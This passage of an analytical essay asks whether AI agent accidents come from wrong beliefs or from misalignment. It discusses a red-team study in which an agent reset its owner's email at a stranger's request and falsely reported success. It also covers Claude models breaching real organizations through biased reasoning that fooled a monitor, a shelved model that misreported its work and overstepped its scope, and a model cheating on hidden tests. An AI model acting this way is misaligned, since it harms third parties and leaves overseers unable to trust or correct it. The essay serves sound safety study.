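*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a more deliberate test from February 2026, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open model. They had email accounts and persistent memory, and could run commands on their own virtual machines.

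In the first case study, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked Ash to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it further, it proposed resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. Ash announced that the reset was complete without properly checking that the secret was gone. It had only disabled its own email program and lost access to its mail.

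Ash may have wrongly believed that the reset would delete the email, and it might have stopped if it had known otherwise. But Ash also gave up its owner's access to the mailbox at someone else's request, which would have been a poor decision even if the reset had deleted the email. The case is therefore weak evidence for an accident caused purely by a wrong belief.

A smaller incident in the same study is a better example. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it repeatedly answered messages it had already answered. They first asked it to find a way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. Shapira and colleagues attribute the repetition to an instruction that didn't specify when to stop, but the agent would probably also have stopped if it had had better information about its past replies.

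The study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Its participants were looking for weaknesses, and the researchers departed from the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents. For example, the researchers let people other than the owners give the agents instructions.

### How far these accidents resemble the taxi network's failures

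Researchers had to look inside the taxi network to find out what map it had learned. Uber's engineers, by contrast, gave their car a list of objects, a fixed set of classes and explicit rules for predicting movement. They had chosen the rule that discarded previous positions and could fix the problem by changing it, whereas a false belief in a language model has no comparable line of code to change.

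The Tempe crash comes closest to incoherence. Within a few seconds, the car classified one woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which can't all be true. But it made these classifications one after another, and its stored map of the street played no part in the error. The Cruise taxi had an error in its map, but it mainly misjudged where a person was. The localization failures described earlier were similar, except that in those the taxi network lost track of its own position.

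In the Austin and Gemini cases, the system either didn't know or was wrong about a single fact, which was that the bus's signals were active in Austin and that the folder did not exist in the Gemini case. These accidents are good evidence that systems with acceptable goals cause harm through wrong beliefs. But an agent with a perfectly coherent world model could make either mistake, so they don't show that incoherence in a learned world model has caused a serious accident.

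### Why an agent's explanation is not enough

In the driving cases, investigators had records from before the harm occurred. Uber's software had recorded "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact. Replit's agent, by contrast, gave its explanation after the deletion, when a user asked what had gone wrong. A language model produces such an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without accurately describing what caused the action.

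The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried and succeeded. Its report that it had panicked deserves even less trust than that claim, because nobody can check the report against the database.

People also give inaccurate accounts after accidents. Shortly after midnight on the night of the San Francisco crash, Cruise's communications staff, who did not yet know about the dragging, drafted a statement that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately after impact. About three and a half hours later, an engineer examined data from the remote assistance centre and told his colleagues that the car had moved again. The company could correct the statement because it had an independent record of what the car did.

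For a software agent, the nearest equivalent is a complete transcript with the output of every command. If Gemini's transcript contains an error message from the attempt to create the folder, the agent had the information and failed to use it. If the command failed without a message, the agent could only have learned of the failure by checking. A transcript still doesn't show which belief led to the action. Shapira and colleagues state that when they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean its observable behaviour and its own reports, and they make no claim about its internal representations. To investigate the belief itself, someone would need to restore the agent to its state just before the accident and run the belief-correction test described earlier.

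## Did Claude breach real organizations in 2026 because of a wrong belief?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run belief-correction tests on agents that caused real harm. During security tests in 2026, several Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic first attributed the break-ins mainly to this false belief, but withdrew much of that explanation six weeks later. Its tests suggest that a wrong belief played a part in every run but was not enough to explain the behavior of one model, Claude Mythos 5.

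### What the models believed

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in an invented scenario and find a hidden piece of information, called the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

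Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organizations. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models had first broken out of a sealed environment, while Claude used a connection that was already open, so a false belief about being offline explains less in OpenAI's case.

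In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a seventh run, from January, which the first search had missed. The models differed in what they took their real targets to be:

| Model | Runs | What it took the target to be | How it handled contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Part of the exercise | Briefly considered that the machines might be unrelated, then carried on |
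| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Almost never asked whether it had permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Part of a simulated internet | Explained it away and never tested the idea |
| Internal research model | 1 | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | Tested the idea, reached the wrong conclusion, and later stopped |

### A false belief from the operators

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) Anthropic also called the models' belief arguably reasonable. Designers of such exercises often include realistic details, so looking real is not clear evidence that a target is real.

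This explanation fits the early version of Opus 4.6 best. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the run going. It then mistook another organization's machine for part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the run and interrupted it with questions, the model said in 79% of answers that the machines had been built for the exercise and in 21% that they were real systems taking part. It never said that they were unrelated to it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the model was "fundamentally confused about what is happening" (*Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*). Anthropic has studied this run less closely than the others.

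Even in this case, the operators caused only part of the mistake. The model never described its surroundings as simulated. The instructions left open what the exercise included, and the model got this wrong and never checked whether it had permission.

Another incident suggests that Mythos 5 can overstep even when no one has falsely told it that it's offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the model also took unauthorized actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. The model may still have had other wrong beliefs in that test.

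The same post, from 31 August, recommends that testers phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, a model that finds an open connection has reason to conclude that the internet it has reached is fake. The instruction still applies after the model finds the connection.

### Failing to revise the belief

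A model isn't at fault for believing something false that its operators told it, but it may be at fault for keeping the belief despite strong evidence against it. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation because its operators said so, and each observation is twice as likely if the internet is real. The odds that the internet is real start at 1 to 99 and double with each independent observation. After seven observations they are 128 to 99, so the model should think the internet is probably real. The Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so trust in the operators can't justify the belief for long.

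The calculation can't correct a model's belief that it is in a perfect copy of the internet, because a perfect copy would produce the same observations as the real one and the odds would never change. The internal research model ended up close to this position. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, decided that it was in a sealed replica, and then fitted later evidence to that conclusion. The route planner did much the same when it interpreted the queue at the closed bridge as a traffic jam. The research model would have done better to estimate how likely it was that anyone had copied the whole internet for one exercise.

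The models also misread some of the evidence because their knowledge was out of date. Mythos 5 took the date 2026 on the systems it reached as proof that the environment was staged, and the research model also suspected a "future-dated" replica. In one of Anthropic's later simulated tests, a Claude model reasoned that the real year was 2025. A model that believes this will treat a correct date as evidence that the environment is fake. The mistake is similar to the taxi network's localization errors, except that the model was wrong about the time instead of its position. Mythos 5 also failed to recognise the real authorities that certify the identity of websites.

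Training may have made the belief more persistent. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would be a case of distribution shift.

To test whether the models could have read the evidence correctly, the researchers showed each piece, without the rest of the run, to separate copies of the same models. Copies of the research model judged that 66% of the evidence from its period of testing pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. For Mythos 5, the figures were 79% and 1%.

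This comparison overstates the bias. The copies saw each piece of evidence without the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. A model that has read this statement should demand more evidence. The 1% also counts only what Mythos 5 wrote unprompted, and in 27% of cases it did not comment on the question. But in 72% of cases it described the evidence as part of the simulation, so its silence cannot explain the whole difference.

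The research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism because the model was the newest of the three. But when the researchers replayed the run from that moment for up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each block of ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within a hundred actions in about 43% of cases. If its choices were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

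Whether the research model stopped did depend on what it believed. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it stopped every time. With a neutral statement, it stopped 14% of the time. As in the grid-world experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the model may have followed the inserted sentence without changing its belief. Still, these results support the view that the model would have left the company alone if it had firmly believed the company was real.

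### Reasoning bent towards the task

Mythos 5's behavior is much harder to explain this way. It planned to publish a harmful software package in a public registry and noted that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself back into believing that the internet was simulated, and 15 real systems installed the package.

The researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to this plan, adding stronger evidence that the registry was real. The model said that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the new evidence. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays in both cases. In one, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". If the model had been acting only on a false belief, it should have become more cautious as it came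 to doubt that belief.

When the model was told explicitly that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet, it did not publish the package as planned in any replay. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. This doesn't establish that the false belief was the cause, because, as the folder example showed, certainty of harm can also stop an agent that gives the harm very little weight. It is more informative that the model often carried on when it was unsure.

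Its own estimates support the same conclusion. During one replay, the researchers asked for the probability that the target was real, and Mythos 5 answered 5%. By the rule from the folder example, going ahead at 5% makes sense only if the agent treats an attack on a real organization as less than 19 times as bad as a step towards the flag is good. The calculation is rough because the next step was only preparatory, and the model said it would abort if it saw signs of a genuine identity check.

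When the researchers asked why it was proceeding despite the 5%, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to "1 to 2% or less". It had learned nothing new about the target, but the question had given it a reason to stop. In 56% of the exchanges where the model admitted some chance of real harm and was then asked this question, it went back to being certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. A motivated belief, as described earlier, would produce this pattern.

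The model's answers also changed during the run in a way that the evidence can't explain. As signs of a real internet accumulated, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems less often. The rate fell from about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the plan to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when it published the package. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers told it that its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

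A simpler explanation for some of this may be that an agent continues an attack just because it has already begun, and produces reasons that justify continuing. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it worked for three turns in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the two other incidents it studied closely.

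One training experiment suggests that the pressure to finish distorts the reasoning. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, this version's reasoning averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Better knowledge is hard to credit for the improvement, because such tasks teach a model when to give up rather than how to recognise the real internet. However, another model did the scoring, and the scenarios were simulated. Anthropic had removed early versions of these tasks from the released model's training and now considers that a mistake.

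The research model showed some of the same bias. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real targets alone but always began looking for others that it could regard as simulated. When they gave it permission to end an impossible task without penalty, it always ended the task within four turns of losing its original target. This shows that the pressure to finish affected its behaviour, but not that it changed its belief, because the researchers measured whether the model stopped and not whether it now judged the internet to be real.

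None of this establishes that Mythos 5 knew its environment was real. The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that something was real. But these translations can contain false details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

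### Right about the company, wrong about permission

Opus 4.7 did not believe its target was simulated, so that belief can't explain what it did. In July, Anthropic reported that the model recognised the target as real in all four runs, and in two of them reasoned that a real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the target was real did not make it stop in any of the runs. Anthropic has since examined only the most aggressive run in depth, and describes the others as largely similar.

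In replays of that run, 89% of the model's answers described the company as real and 75% described access to its system as permitted. The mistake was partly understandable, since the company's name was almost identical to that of the invented target. The researchers then corrected each belief separately. Adding a record that showed the business was several years old barely changed the result. The model acted against the company in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

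The belief about permission therefore seems to have mattered much more than the belief about reality. But a notice that forbids access gives an instruction as well as information, so we can't tell from these replays whether the model had been misinformed or was just willing to continue until someone forbade it.

Opus 4.7's belief was negligent in the sense used earlier, because the model could easily have corrected it by considering one question. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not cover one. The wording may have suggested that answer, but without such a question, the model considered ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. It had also recognized that it was handling the data of real users, who were unlikely to have agreed to take part in an exercise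 even if the company had.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its August post, Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real. In its September assessment, Anthropic still identified both problems but called them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

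Anthropic still maintains that the models had no goals beyond the assigned task and did not try to hide what they did. Models like that could still be misaligned. The operators wanted the flag, but not regardless of the harm to outsiders, and a model that gives almost no weight to that harm is not pursuing the goal they intended.

Critics had objected to the earlier explanation. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that the earliest of the incidents known in July had gone undetected for about three months. It also objected that it had requested evidence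 from outside the transcripts precisely to rule out a model that "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion".

That objection applies to software as well as to investigators. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 run. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning described everything as simulated and the monitor therefore treated the actions as harmless. When the researchers gave it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with access to further transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

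## Do such accidents disappear as models improve, while misalignment remains?

A model that knew more than Mythos 5 might have recognised that its targets were real. That would have removed the false belief, but not necessarily the willingness to carry on. One well-known argument holds that this difference is general, so that better models will stop having accidents caused by wrong beliefs but may still be misaligned. It has three premises:

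1. A wrong belief makes an agent do its tasks worse.
2. Developers train for performance and customers pay for it, so both push wrong beliefs out.
3. A wrong goal that scores well in training meets no such pressure.

If all three are true, capability accidents correct themselves and misalignment does not. Safety researchers could then leave wrong beliefs to ordinary product development.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the core of this argument in a 2022 essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He wrote, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," and training then adjusts the network until its predictions improve. He argued that questions about what the world is like have roughly one right answer, and that training pushes any system towards it. But many different goals are consistent, and a goal can fit the training tests and differ from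 the intended one elsewhere without anything in the world contradicting it. His example is human evolution, which selected only for reproduction but produced a species that can fly to the Moon and uses contraception.

Yudkowsky was writing about systems much more capable than people, and he didn't claim that today's agents will soon stop deleting the wrong folder.

### Wrong beliefs that training leaves alone

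Training works against a wrong belief only if the belief leads to wrong predictions during training. Several networks described earlier had faulty or narrow world models that did little or no harm to their training scores. The shortest-path taxi network planned excellent routes with hardly any usable street map, and the ellipse-based orbit network predicted better than the force-based one. Yudkowsky describes a wrong goal as fitting the tested cases but failing on a wider range, and this description applies to these world models too.

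Even when a wrong belief produces wrong predictions, training creates little pressure to correct it if those predictions come up only in rare situations. Removing an error of 1 in a situation that makes up one part in 100,000 of the data lowers the average error by 0.00001. Reducing the error by 0.01 in a situation that makes up half the data lowers the average by 0.005, 500 times as much.

After training, beliefs and goals differ in whether the system can encounter evidence against them. When the route planner reaches the closed bridge, it sees evidence against its belief, and a more capable planner could use that evidence to find another way. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin sees nothing that counts against its goal.

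This makes self-correction plausible for beliefs that an agent can check before it acts. It is less plausible when the first clear evidence of a mistake is the damage itself, such as a deleted directory. A capable model can also explain away evidence that it is wrong. The Claude research model stopped after recognising a real company, but only in a few of its replays.

### Errors on fixed tasks have fallen fast

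The best evidence for the first two premises comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do more than a hundred software tasks, and the time they take on each task sets its length. METR then fits a curve to an agent's chance of success at each length. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

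The time horizons of AI agents have grown exponentially for years. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. This is the expected result if the argument is right, because agents that misread their situation fail long tasks, and developers have found ways to make them fail less.

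In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from a previous best of 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute had just been asking a panel of experts to forecast the best 80% horizon at the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, which Mythos Preview almost reached with more than seven months to go.

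The gap between 16 hours and 3 hours matters for accidents, because few people would let an agent work unsupervised if it failed one task in five. We can extend the curve to see what higher standards would imply. If the odds of success depend on task length t and the 50% horizon h in the form

odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

then the two figures for Mythos Preview give a k of about 0.84, and the curve continues like this:

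| Chance of success | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 16 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the same curve gives even shorter lengths in the bottom rows. None of these figures is an accident rate, because most failures are harmless, such as a program that doesn't run.

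The curve also shows roughly how fast errors fall on a fixed task. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. If horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape, failures on tasks of a given length should become about a sixth as common within a year.

Progress of this kind is easiest where someone can check the result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Agents were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Training by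 reward is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, so it probably does less to correct wrong beliefs there.

Results from real work are also less impressive. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Naam takes this as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate progress, but part of the difference could also come from users giving better agents harder work. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scored just 12% on a benchmark of new professional tasks designed to be difficult. An agent's error rate can therefore fall on every fixed task but stay high on the tasks people actually give it.

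### Are the remaining failures easier to predict?

Accidents would be easier to prevent if agents failed on the same tasks every time, or could at least predict their failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 for both properties, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the study used 26 of its 50 tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

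Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents how confident they were in their finished work. To measure consistency, they took the share p of attempts at a task that succeeded and calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and an agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Consistent failure gets the top score by design, because users can learn not to give the agent tasks it always fails.

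Although the models had become much more accurate, their overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents performed well when tools broke, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Similarly, the smaller taxi network lost its position less often than the larger one.

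A more recent figure also suggests that consistency is still a problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial and business analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would be right 91% of the time on each attempt. A user who tried it once would see it succeed far more often than someone who needed it to be right every time.

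Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability needs no separate attention because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept this for a model that is never wrong, but current models are far from that. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. For example, one may fail on an identifiable set of tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time.

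Their results don't contradict the evidence that errors are becoming rarer. The researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so an agent whose failure rate fell from 40% to 10% might get the same reliability score as before, despite failing a quarter as often. The small gains in reliability suggest only that the remaining failures are about as hard to predict as earlier ones were. The study also used one software setup per benchmark, and others might give different results.

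Calibration is the property most directly related to wrong beliefs. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Many older models were poorly calibrated, and recent ones are noticeably better, especially the Claude models. Some of the apparent overconfidence on τ-bench arose because the benchmark marked correct answers as wrong, and measured calibration improved once the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

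Even a well-calibrated agent may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks need checking. Rabanser and colleagues also measured discrimination, the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. The agents also reported their confidence only after finishing a task, which is too late to prevent a mistake such as deleting the wrong folder.

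The results for harmful errors are more encouraging. On τ-bench, the newest models broke rules (for example, by changing a booking without authorization) much less often than older ones. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model judged the violations, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the results support the second premise.

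### Fewer errors per action, more actions

All of this evidence concerns how often agents fail. How much harm they do also depends on how much work they get and what they have access to:

total harm = number of actions × chance of a harmful error per action × average damage per error

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and make one harmful error in every 10,000, or 10 a day. The next model makes one harmful error in every 100,000 actions, but the company now trusts it with 10 million actions a day. The number of accidents rises tenfold, to 100 a day, even though the error rate has fallen by 90%.

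These figures are invented, but improvement does encourage people to give agents more work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a person reviewed each suggestion before it took effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. As agents improve, users have more reason to stop reviewing their work and to give them access to live systems. Agents then take more actions, and each error does more damage on average. On the rough estimate above, the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length falls to a sixth of its previous value each year, so total failures would still rise if the number of such tasks grew more than sixfold a year.

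A rising number of accidents isn't necessarily bad overall. If people had done the same 10 million actions and made one harmful error in every 20,000, there would have been 500 accidents a day instead of 100. But those accidents would have been spread over many people with different habits, while copies of one model share weights and so are likely to share the same wrong beliefs.

The calculation also assumes that the agents keep making errors at the same rate, but developers can train on any failure they see. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate faults, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident on any action. At first, it has about one accident per 1,000 actions. If developers successfully repair each fault after its first accident, the model can cause at most 1,000 accidents, however much it is used, though heavier use makes them happen sooner.

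This is the best case for self-correction, and something like it happened when Uber changed the software that had kept discarding a pedestrian's previous positions. It depends on someone noticing each failure, which is doubtful when a benchmark scores a run as solved even though the agent destroyed an experiment. It also requires that each repair fix the underlying fault and not just the example that revealed it, that new models and tools not bring many new faults, and that the first accident be tolerable.

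### Repairing superhuman Go programs

Research on the board game Go shows how hard the underlying fault can be to repair. KataGo plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained another program to find its weaknesses. The most successful strategy, called the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The attack succeeded even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

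KataGo's developers responded by training it against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training the program on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, repeatedly training attackers and defenders against each other, and using a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the cyclic attack, so the defences had fixed particular examples of the weakness but left much of it in place.

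Go is a favourable setting for self-correction because the rules are exact, every defeat counts against the program in training, and it can play as many games as its developers can pay for. If a program can still misjudge rings of stones after such training, agents that get much less feedback could well keep inaccurate models of rare states.

However, these experiments are weak evidence of how often such accidents happen by chance. The attackers searched for positions that KataGo misjudges, which ordinary opponents seldom create. Most users of a software agent aren't trying to make it fail, but an agent that reads email and web pages will sometimes encounter text from people who are.

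### Do wrong goals meet no pressure?

If a wrong goal leads to exactly the same actions as the intended one throughout training, both goals receive the same training scores. But developers also test models outside training and then change the training to correct the problems they find. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Anthropic retrained Mythos 5 and made its reasoning less biased towards finishing the task.

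Developers can also refuse to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with users. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI said it would look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The prospect of losing a product launch gives developers a strong commercial reason to prevent bad goals, or at least those that tests can reveal.

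The same case shows that greater capability doesn't bring this correction by itself. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but worse at staying within its limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its authorized scope. Training for persistence may have caused part of the problem, though OpenAI had not yet established the cause. Wrong beliefs about what the user had permitted may also have caused some of the overstepping, as they did with Opus 4.7.

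OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI seems not to have fully fixed the earlier model's problems. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Both comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

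The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These abilities make wrong goals harder to detect and correct, but have little similar effect on wrong beliefs. An agent that cares too little about damage might recognise a test, behave well in it, and delete a live folder later. Developers would reward its behaviour in the test and leave its goal unchanged. If an agent instead mistakes the live folder for a spare copy, it will usually make the same mistake whether or not it recognises a test.

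Training can sometimes even favour the wrong goal. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup, although the wording of its prompts may have affected the rate. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work with code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR found these attempts and could decide how to score them, but a training process that missed one would reward the model for cheating. More capable models can probably find more ways to cheat, so this problem could grow as models improve.

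### What remains of the argument

The first premise holds for beliefs that affect common tasks. It is weakest for beliefs that are wrong only in rare states, and these beliefs are the most likely to remain wrong when a developer releases a model.

The second premise is well supported as a claim about error rates per task, at least where someone can check the results. Total harm may not fall, however, because it also depends on how much work and access people give to agents, and on how much of a fault each repair removes. The Go results are a reason to doubt that repairs will generalise well, but nobody has shown that total harm from such accidents must rise.

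The third premise is too strong, since developers do find and train against bad goals. It does hold for bad goals that tests don't reveal, and better models may be better at passing tests without having the intended goal. Misalignment therefore tends to correct itself less than wrong beliefs do. But an agent's owner could still see more accidents each year after switching to a model that makes fewer mistakes per task, even if the model's goals are exactly right.

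## Do more capable models fail consistently or erratically?

A model that gets a tenth of its answers wrong may fail on the same questions every time or on different ones at each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how the consistency of errors changes as models grow and tasks get longer. They wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Their results help show how consistent errors are, but consistency is a poor guide to whether an error came from a wrong goal or a wrong belief.

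### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Let y be the right answer, f the model's answer on one attempt, and f̂ the average of its answers. The average squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

average of ‖f − y‖² = ‖f̂ − y‖² + average of ‖f − f̂‖²

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the average answer to the right one. Variance measures how far single attempts stray from the average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

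error-incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence by adding up the variance over a set of questions and dividing by the total error. A score of 0 means the model gives the same answers every time, including the same mistakes. Incoherence in this sense is unrelated to the incoherence of the taxi network's directions, which could not all be true of one city.

Take a question with four options, of which A is right, and write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A model that picks A 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly has an average answer of (0.6, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133). Its bias² is 0.4² + 3 × 0.133², or 0.213. If a model picks one option per attempt, its variance equals the chance that two attempts give different answers, which here is 1 − (0.6² + 3 × 0.133²), or 0.587. The table compares this model with three others:

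| Behaviour on the question | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Right 60% of the time, errors spread evenly | 0.213 | 0.587 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Right 98% of the time, always the same wrong answer otherwise | 0.0008 | 0.0392 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

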